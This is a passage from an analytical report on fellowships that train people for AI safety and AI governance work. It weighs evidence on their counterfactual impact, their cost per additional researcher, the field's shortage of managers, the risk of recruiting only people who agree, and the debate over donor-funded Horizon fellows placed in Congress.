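This is a more modest claim than most programmes make, and the cut from 21 people to eight shows how much of an apparent effect can disappear on closer inspection. It is still a judgement about individuals, with no comparison group. Some of the eight might have published anyway, and people who moved into policy or operations without publishing would not be counted. The sample is also small, so 8 out of 101 is consistent with a true share of about 4% to 15%.

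Holton and Yagudin disclose that the camp's organisers commissioned their evaluation and that Arb's two directors, one of whom is Yagudin, had attended the camp. Holton led the investigation independently, though the directors and the organisers could comment on a draft. He expected to find that almost everyone had already been heading for the field, and was surprised by how many had not.

In its 2023 account of how its programme was supposed to work, ERA rated its confidence in each step. It had high confidence that people wanted such a fellowship, with more than 600 applicants that year, but low confidence that fellows would stay in existential-risk research. From personal contacts and what it called "rough googling", it guessed that about 80% of alumni were doing relevant work and about 60% direct research, although most were still studying for degrees. None of this shows what ERA caused,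 but an evaluator could use the ratings to decide which assumptions to test first.

In 2026, after reading Thomas-Walters's post, ML4Good published an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment gives a response rate, allows for people who did not reply, and reports a full cost per outcome with caveats. ML4Good chose its measures before sending out the alumni survey, though not before the courses ran. It has no comparison group yet but intends to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort. If it does, it may be the first of these organisations to publish results with a comparison group.

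### Results from other sciences

Researchers have used the cut-off method on scientific grants for years, because funding agencies keep scores for everyone who applies. *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) covers applicants for postdoctoral fellowships from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2000. A fellowship led to about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of roughly 20%. The effect is modest, and many unsuccessful applicants probably found other funding for their research, as rejected applicants to AI safety programmes sometimes do.

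The effect on later funding can be much larger. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018), cited by Thomas-Walters, examines a Dutch grant programme for recent PhD graduates. Applicants just above the funding cutoff received more than twice as much research money over the following eight years as those just below it, a difference of about €180,000. The study found no sign that the winners had done better research with the first grant. Part of the gap arose because unsuccessful applicants applied for fewer grants afterwards.

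That result casts doubt on judging fellowships by placement rates. A fellowship could produce a wide gap between fellows and narrowly rejected applicants by giving the fellows a credential and discouraging the applicants it rejects. The evaluation would then count the harm to rejected applicants as a benefit of the programme.

Rejection can make people more likely to leave a field without making those who stay less successful. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared junior scientists who narrowly won or narrowly missed a major NIH grant. A near-miss raised the chance of permanently disappearing from the NIH system by more than 10%, yet those who missed and carried on later produced more influential papers than the narrow winners. The researchers tested whether this was because weaker scientists had left, and concluded that their departure did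 not fully explain the difference.

All three studies concern people who already had doctorates, in sciences with thousands of jobs and an established route into them. A lawyer with no contacts in AI governance might gain far more from a first fellowship than a biologist does from another grant, or less if there are too few jobs afterwards. The studies show that this kind of evaluation is practical, and that a prestigious award can affect the winner's career more than the work itself.

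### The cost of one additional researcher

If a place costs a donor *C* and raises a fellow's chance of staying in the field by *d*, the donor pays *C*/*d* for each additional researcher. MATS's marginal cost of $40,800 is the right value of *C* when *d* comes from comparing applicants near the cut-off, because both figures describe what happens when a programme admits a few more people. The last column of the table assumes that half of the fellows who stay because of the programme take jobs that equally good people would otherwise have filled.

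| Rise in the chance of staying | Cost per additional researcher | If half only replace someone else |
|---|---|---|
| 40 points | $102,000 | $204,000 |
| 20 points | $204,000 | $408,000 |
| 10 points | $408,000 | $816,000 |

Because the effect is uncertain, so is the cost of each additional researcher. With 30 people on each side of the cut-off, the interval runs from −4 to +44 points, so an additional researcher could cost as little as $93,000, or no amount of money spent this way would produce one. With 85 people on each side and the same 20-point gap, the range would be about $120,000 to $680,000. This is still very wide, but a donor could rule out that the programme did nothing.

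Arb Research estimated that AI Safety Camp spends $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher, or $6,000 to $60,000 on more extreme assumptions. Even if every MATS fellow joined the field because of the programme, MATS would spend $40,800 per new researcher, which is above the first range. The camp looks cheaper because a place costs $600 to $3,000. But it reaches people earlier, and some of them may also need a MATS place before anyone hires them, so the full cost of producing one researcher may include both programmes. These figures also don't measure how good the new researchers are.

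Future Academy, a career programme with coaching, reported a cost of $11,000 per fellow but about $10,000 per "counterfactual" career contribution. That implies more contributions than fellows, so the second figure cannot be a cost per additional person. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* instead estimates the quality-adjusted years of research that a programme adds, which accounts for both speed and ability. Its tentative results favour student groups and undergraduate research stipends over two other student programmes. The unit is sensible, but the model takes the counterfactual effect as an assumption.

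Whether $204,000 is a good price depends partly on who pays the researcher afterwards. Arb Research estimated from the Long-Term Future Fund's grants that supporting an existing researcher costs about $80,000 a year, so the same money would pay for roughly two and a half years of work by someone already in the field. If a government or a company employs the new researcher for ten years, the fellowship was good value for its donor. If the donor has to pay the salary too, the $204,000 buys only the chance to fund this person instead of someone already available.

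MATS plans to add 40 places to its summer and winter rounds for about $1.6 million. This would bring 16 additional people into the field if a place raises a participant's chance of entering it by 40 percentage points, but only four if it raises that chance by 10 points.

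## What fellowships have done to the field

Fellows can affect a field in ways that their own careers do not show, such as by developing a line of research that others take up, founding an organisation, or carrying ideas from one institution to another. Most of the known examples come from the programmes themselves, which have an incentive to choose flattering ones, but some are detailed enough to check how much influence the fellows had.

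### Research that fellows took with them

Four of the 12 people in the first IAPS cohort worked on how governments or companies could check what others do with AI. Romeo Dean and Christian Chung studied whether major powers can monitor each other's AI development, and what this would mean for a treaty. Tao Burga looked at on-chip mechanisms, features built into AI chips that could report or limit the chips' use. Vinay Hiremath designed a way to audit the use of AI while protecting users' privacy.

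All four had a way to continue this kind of work afterwards. Hiremath accepted a job at GovAI on international policy and standards. Burga had co-written a paper with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, on what on-chip mechanisms could be worth to American chip firms, and planned another project with CNAS. Dean was to join the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit that a former OpenAI researcher founded. Chung planned to carry on through a fellowship at RAND and his PhD. The subject is older than the cohort, so the fellowship added people to an existing agenda and spread them across several institutions.

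A fellowship can also change what happens to research already under way. In a testimonial for ERA, a 2025 fellow says the programme had "a big counterfactual impact" on *Deep Ignorance*, a technical paper on removing dangerous material from AI training data. Advice from a research manager, speakers and other fellows persuaded this person to focus on bringing the work to the attention of the leading AI companies. The fellow does not say whether any company then changed how it trains its models.

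### Three routes to official use

Within a few months, Amin Oueslati went from studying rules to helping draft the EU's Code of Practice, which describes how providers of general-purpose AI models can comply with the AI Act. During his IAPS fellowship, he led The Future Society's contribution on identifying and reducing risks. He then joined the non-profit's Berlin office to represent it in the two working groups on those subjects. Jonathan Schmidt, from the same cohort, analysed drafts of the code and joined the organisation's Brussels team.

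This shows that fellows took part in an official process, but not that they changed the result. Many other organisations also commented on the drafts. Comparing The Future Society's submissions with each version of the code could reveal more, although several groups may have asked for the same change.

Claire Dennis, the ERA fellow who later moved to GovAI and Microsoft, co-wrote a report on the role the United Nations could play in governing AI models. Her collaborators came from UN University and the Simon Institute. ERA also says that at GovAI she "led the International Report on AI Safety". If this means the International AI Safety Report, she can have led only part of it, because the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs that expert review.

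The third case has the best evidence of official demand. Sumaya Nur Adan spent her IAPS fellowship on the international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI. She planned to keep working with IAPS on a platform for governments to share what they know about AI safety policy. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, had commissioned the platform.

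In all three cases, an organisation that already had access to officials did much to get the work used. An equally good paper written at an organisation without such access may not reach any officials. For governance programmes, the choice of host organisation could therefore matter as much as the choice of fellow.

### Founders, and the organisations they join

According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, MATS, which is mainly a technical programme, reports that 10% of its alumni from before 2025 founded AI safety organisations. If that covers about 271 people, around 27 were founders, but the number of organisations may be lower because some may have been founded jointly.

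Some founders start their organisations before they become fellows. Jamie Bernardi co-founded BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory AI safety courses, before his IAPS fellowship. A list of organisations founded by IAPS alumni would include BlueDot, even though IAPS had nothing to do with its creation. Founding and fellowship dates would show which came first, but programmes seldom include them in their lists of successes.

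Fellows also work for organisations that other people founded. Besides Dean, the AI Futures Project had help from Dillon Nguyen and Vy Tran, two members of the Generator Residency, a three-month programme in Berkeley for people who want to do work other than research. According to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, they proofread the project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, checked some of the modelling by hand and tracked public reaction online. A small organisation can publish more with this kind of help, though people are unlikely to count it as a fellowship's achievement.

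Governments and established think tanks have hired fellows too. Of the 27 alumni ERA chose to display, four are at the British and American government institutes for AI safety, two are at RAND and one is at the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Most of the other 20 work for organisations in the AI safety community, including GovAI, Constellation and Coefficient Giving.

### What older fellowships had around them

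Foundations have used fellowships to build fields for over a century. In 1919 the Rockefeller Foundation began funding fellowships for American physicists and chemists with new doctorates. During the 1920s another Rockefeller organisation, the International Education Board, sent promising scientists to leading laboratories abroad. Werner Heisenberg went to Copenhagen on one of its fellowships to work with Niels Bohr.

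Historians generally credit these fellowships with giving young scientists time for research that they would otherwise have spent teaching, and with helping new physics spread from Europe to the United States. But Rockefeller money also enlarged Bohr's institute, paid for a mathematics institute in Göttingen and strengthened science departments at American universities. A returning fellow could hope for a permanent post, a laboratory and students of his own.

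The Ford Foundation did something similar for area studies, the study of regions such as Africa or the Soviet Union. From the early 1950s it paid young scholars to learn languages and do fieldwork, and it gave universities large grants for research centres. The US government also funded centres and language training from 1958. In most accounts, the field grew in large part because of these fellowships and centres, and because of the Cold War demand for experts. Historians still argue about how far the donors and the government shaped what scholars chose to study.

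A three-month fellowship at GovAI or ERA cannot do what these programmes did. It is too short for fellows to learn a difficult language or run a long study, and it creates no professorships and no journal where people who disagree with the field's funders can publish. Fellowships could still contribute to a lasting field if governments and universities create the posts, but more fellowships would not make up for a lack of posts.

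A fellowship has an easier task when the jobs already exist. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's health policy fellowships bring medical professionals to work in Congress for a year. According to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026), Travis Moore copied that model when he founded TechCongress, which places technology experts in Congress. Both programmes had to persuade people to take a different job for a year and, if possible, stay, but neither had to create an academic discipline.

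### Too many researchers, too few managers

Christopher Clay, who tracked the 647 alumni, argued in August 2025 that the field trains too many researchers and too few people for its other jobs. He found more than 20 full-time fellowships and thought only three of them were for people who did not want to do research. But in a survey he cited, the skills that 25 leaders in effective altruism most wanted included leadership, policy expertise and dealing with the media.

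Clay worried partly that research fellowships waste talent. People who become managers or advocates after a fellowship got in because they were unusually good at research, which may be only their second-best skill. Someone whose research is not quite good enough for a fellowship might be outstanding at government work but never get the chance to show it. Employers make this worse by treating a research fellowship as proof of commitment, even for jobs that involve no research.

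Clay illustrated this with two candidates for a management job. One had done MATS, started in research and worked up, while the other had a business degree and had managed people at a technology company. A reader with a lot of hiring experience said he would choose the first, because he could teach a researcher to manage people but could not give a manager enough technical understanding to set priorities. A former civil servant who had once taught mathematics to non-technical staff at an effective altruism organisation, and seen them all drop out, agreed.

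That argument is good for people who lead technical teams, but much weaker for those who run payroll, organise conferences or meet legislators. A programme that trains only researchers will also never find out how many good managers it could have attracted.

The best-known numbers come from *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, an April 2026 post announcing the Generator Residency. It compares a forecast of 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows in 2026, from around 20 programmes, with about 300 fellows from seven other programmes. That would be about seven or eight research fellows for each fellow in the other programmes.

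The comparison is unclear because both groups are mixed. The research total includes governance programmes such as GovAI and IAPS, as well as large part-time ones such as SPAR, which pairs people with mentors for remote projects. The 300 include people on Horizon and Talos, who mostly go into policy, along with journalists and founders of new organisations. The field offers few fellowships in management or operations, but the figures don't measure how many people it needs in those jobs.

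The post also reports that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies may attract hundreds of applications but only zero to five people who meet the main requirements. These figures come from the organisers' experience and from anecdotes. The organisers, Kairos and Constellation, were also advertising a programme to solve the problem they described.

Employers may have caused part of the shortage by asking for too much. The post's requirements include commitment to the mission and a good knowledge of AI safety. An operations manager at a think tank replied that a good manager could learn a new subject well enough in two or three weeks. One of the organisers disagreed, because a programme manager in a small team makes strategic decisions every week and newcomers can take months to make them well. Several participants in *AI safety is maturing. Is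 its generalist talent pipeline?*, an inquiry into the same shortage, agreed with the operations manager that a senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most such jobs in weeks. They thought the judgement and outside contacts the jobs require take years to acquire.

If they are right, the field could fill some vacancies faster by recruiting experienced people and teaching them about AI than by training recent graduates. Jobs that depend on knowing the field's people and disputes, such as advising donors, may be an exception.

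The Generator Residency took 27 people in summer 2026. Joe Hajj interviewed more than ten managers in AI safety about their difficulties and used the results to design a workshop series for new managers. Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton organised a three-day workshop for experienced professionals, and Manon Kempermann and Damin Curtis planned an eight-day Washington course for 15 technical people interested in policy. The programme was meant to supply managers and operators, but by a rough count at least 15 of the 27 participants worked on recruiting, training or placing other people, which may be what the field needs.

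GovAI's response is its Applied Track, which pays the same stipend as its research fellowship. GovAI says past participants have managed a policy engagement project, planned communications for a new AI safety organisation and written memos for policy that officials were still developing. The track also welcomes researchers who want to change direction. Three months is enough time to produce a good event or memo, but not to prepare a beginner to be a head of operations.

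Recent funding is in line with this argument. Kairos (2026) announced two years of funding worth $50 million from Coefficient Giving, and reported that MATS had started a track for founders and field-builders. Kairos grew from three staff in January to 12, and plans to have 18 by the end of the year. Some of the money will also go to researchers, because Kairos runs SPAR.

### Whether the field recruits people who agree with it

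A field can become narrow even if nobody tells its members what to think. If funders, mentors and employers all prefer people who already worry about extreme risks from AI, applicants who doubt those risks will be less likely to get a fellowship, a reference or a job. After a few years, most people in the field will share the concern, and a newcomer may take their agreement as evidence that it is justified.

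Some recruitment openly aims to persuade. Chanden Climaco, a Generator resident, arranged for 40 successful debaters to spend a weekend learning about AI safety "and, hopefully, be convinced by" its cause. Organisations are entitled to argue for their views, but a later count of how many of these debaters took AI risk seriously would partly measure how well the weekend had persuaded them, even though debaters are probably harder to convince than most people.

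A 2026 interview study found a similar preference. Its 25 interviews were with experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety and with people who hire or match staff in the field. Five people on the hiring side described questions about applicants' values whose answers depended on familiarity with the community, such as which events an applicant had attended or whether they knew its vocabulary. Applicants from government or business can fail such questions without disagreeing with the community about anything. A public health official with more than 20 years' experience wrote that several people had told her that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety work.

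Shared data could make this worse. Kairos is testing Talent Commons, a database in which organisations can look up people other programmes have trained or interviewed. People can see their own profiles, add to them or opt out. The database should help good candidates get noticed, but it could also spread one programme's preferences and mistakes to every employer that searches it.

Fellows also describe the opposite experience. An ERA fellow from 2024 said the programme let them explore a new research area and test whether it suited them, and one from 2022 said working with the other fellows "definitely changed how I think". All 12 testimonials on ERA's page are favourable, so they cannot show how often people felt pressure to agree. An alumnus who felt out of place at MATS and left less interested in AI safety would probably not appear on such a page.

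The IAPS projects are better evidence of variety. One fellow adapted the electricity industry's model of self-regulation to AI, another studied how the federal government buys AI systems, and a third ran the public consultation for civil society groups before the Paris AI Action Summit. People who consider human extinction unlikely could value all three. The field may therefore be more open about policy questions than about which risks matter most.

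Funders can influence the questions researchers ask as well as the answers they reach. Kairos thanked Coefficient Giving for "substantially shaping the strategy" behind its new plans. A well-informed funder may give excellent advice, but if it gives the same advice to every programme it funds, they could all make the same mistake. A programme could check whether it narrows fellows' views by asking them about the main risks and policies before they start and a year later, and publishing how often they changed their minds in each direction. It would also need to ask rejected applicants, because selection could produce most of the agreement among fellows.

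### Horizon fellows in Congress

The argument about donors' influence has been sharpest over Horizon, which pays people to work in American government offices and think tanks. Open Philanthropy funded the programme's start, setting aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first cohort. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that Horizon fellows worked for Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the Senate majority leader's three main allies on AI legislation. A fellow who had just left OpenAI worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to require companies to get a licence to develop advanced AI. Others worked at the Defense Department, the State Department and two congressional committees.

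Outside funding of this kind is legal. Politico cited the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as allowing non-profits to pay the salaries of fellows in government. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still thought it wrong for fellows to work on subjects in which their funders have policy interests. He described the arrangement as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress".

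The funder was a philanthropy, not an AI company, so Stretton's description depends on the funder's connections to the industry. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board. Open Philanthropy replied that it had not bought shares with the OpenAI grant and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from his investment to philanthropy.

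These replies address the suspicion that the donors wanted to make money, but not the concern about policy, since donors can also influence Congress to advance a sincere belief. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on human extinction would distract legislators from bias, misinformation and other harms that AI already causes. She also thought licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply with it. An Open Philanthropy spokesman argued that rules aimed at the most advanced models would cost the largest companies most, but other experts disputed this.

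Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, said that the programme did not pursue particular policies, choose people for their belief in long-term AI risk or direct them to particular offices. According to a 2022 document, however, the programme would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also valued ideological diversity and did not expect fellows to hold any particular worldview. Even if Horizon later ignored candidates' beliefs, its funder had still decided that Congress should get more help with AI and biotechnology than with, say, housing.

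Former congressman David Skaggs, who once chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where fellows came from. Fortune (2023) overstated the secrecy by describing the influence as covert, since Politico found fellows' names and biographies on Horizon's website. Horizon was less open about money, and Zwetsloot would not say how much of its current funding came from Open Philanthropy. The links between host organisations also deserve disclosure. RAND has hosted Horizon fellows and received Open Philanthropy grants, and its chief executive, Jason Matheny, once sat on Horizon's advisory board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

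It is much harder to show what fellows changed. At least two attended a closed Senate meeting on AI in September 2023. The Senate Commerce Committee later hired its fellow full-time, and a committee aide said the fellow had worked mainly on the CHIPS and Science Act, which includes provisions on AI research. Heinrich's office said senior aides always supervised its fellow. Politico did not identify any legislative text that existed because of a Horizon fellow, and its most detailed example of lobbying for licences concerned a RAND researcher who was not a Horizon fellow.

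Blumenthal's licensing plan did not become law either. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* later described a campaign led by IBM and Meta against strict rules for advanced AI. Representative Ted Lieu, who once called himself "freaked out" by such systems, now said he would need to know what specific harm a law should prevent. The fellows may have slowed this change or improved bills in ways nobody recorded, but they evidently did not control the outcome.

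Fellowships also had far richer competitors. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google $16.5 million, while Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. These sums are not directly comparable with the $3 million for Horizon's first cohort, because a lobbyist has to ask for a meeting, while a fellow works in the office every day and may help write the senator's questions. This makes a fellow more useful to the office, and it is also why it matters who pays the fellow's salary.

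The Horizon Institute for Public Service has grown since the criticism. By early 2026 it had placed more than 80 fellows and was preparing 35 more, its largest cohort, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate*. Horizon says it accepts no government or corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs, a site for grant-seekers. That policy rules out direct payment by AI companies but doesn't show how much comes from any one foundation.

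Horizon's 2027 cohort will start with part-time remote training from January to March on how the federal government works and how to write a memo, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting policy experts. In April and May, fellows will approach the offices that interest them, with introductions and interview practice from Horizon. According to Opportunity Desk (2026), a listings site, most fellows get several offers. Horizon then funds one to two years of full-time work (Horizon Institute for Public Service, 2026). Horizon decides who is available, but its control over placements is limited because the fellow and the office can each refuse a match.

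Horizon now also works with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. In August 2026 the two held a three-day workshop for people considering a career in AI policy, and paid for participants' travel and rooms. The previous year's workshop had 42 participants, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026). The foundation also runs its own fellowship for conservative policy staff. Its director of AI policy, Samuel Hammond, says technical expertise is scarce in Congress, especially on the right. Critics would worry less about several programmes with different funders and politics than about one dominant supplier, provided that offices recruit from more than one of them.

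Fellowships could also help Congress depend less on outside money by supplying people it later hires. TechCongress had placed 130 fellows by the end of 2025, of whom 30 had become full-time congressional staff and five more were about to (27% in total), according to its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that every Horizon fellow who had completed the programme stayed in policy or public service, but this broader category can include a job at a think tank funded by the same donor.

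Zwetsloot told Politico that he hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary because government offices would have their own experts. Congress would have to create permanent jobs for these experts and pay enough to keep them, but AI companies offer the same people salaries and shares that Congress cannot match.
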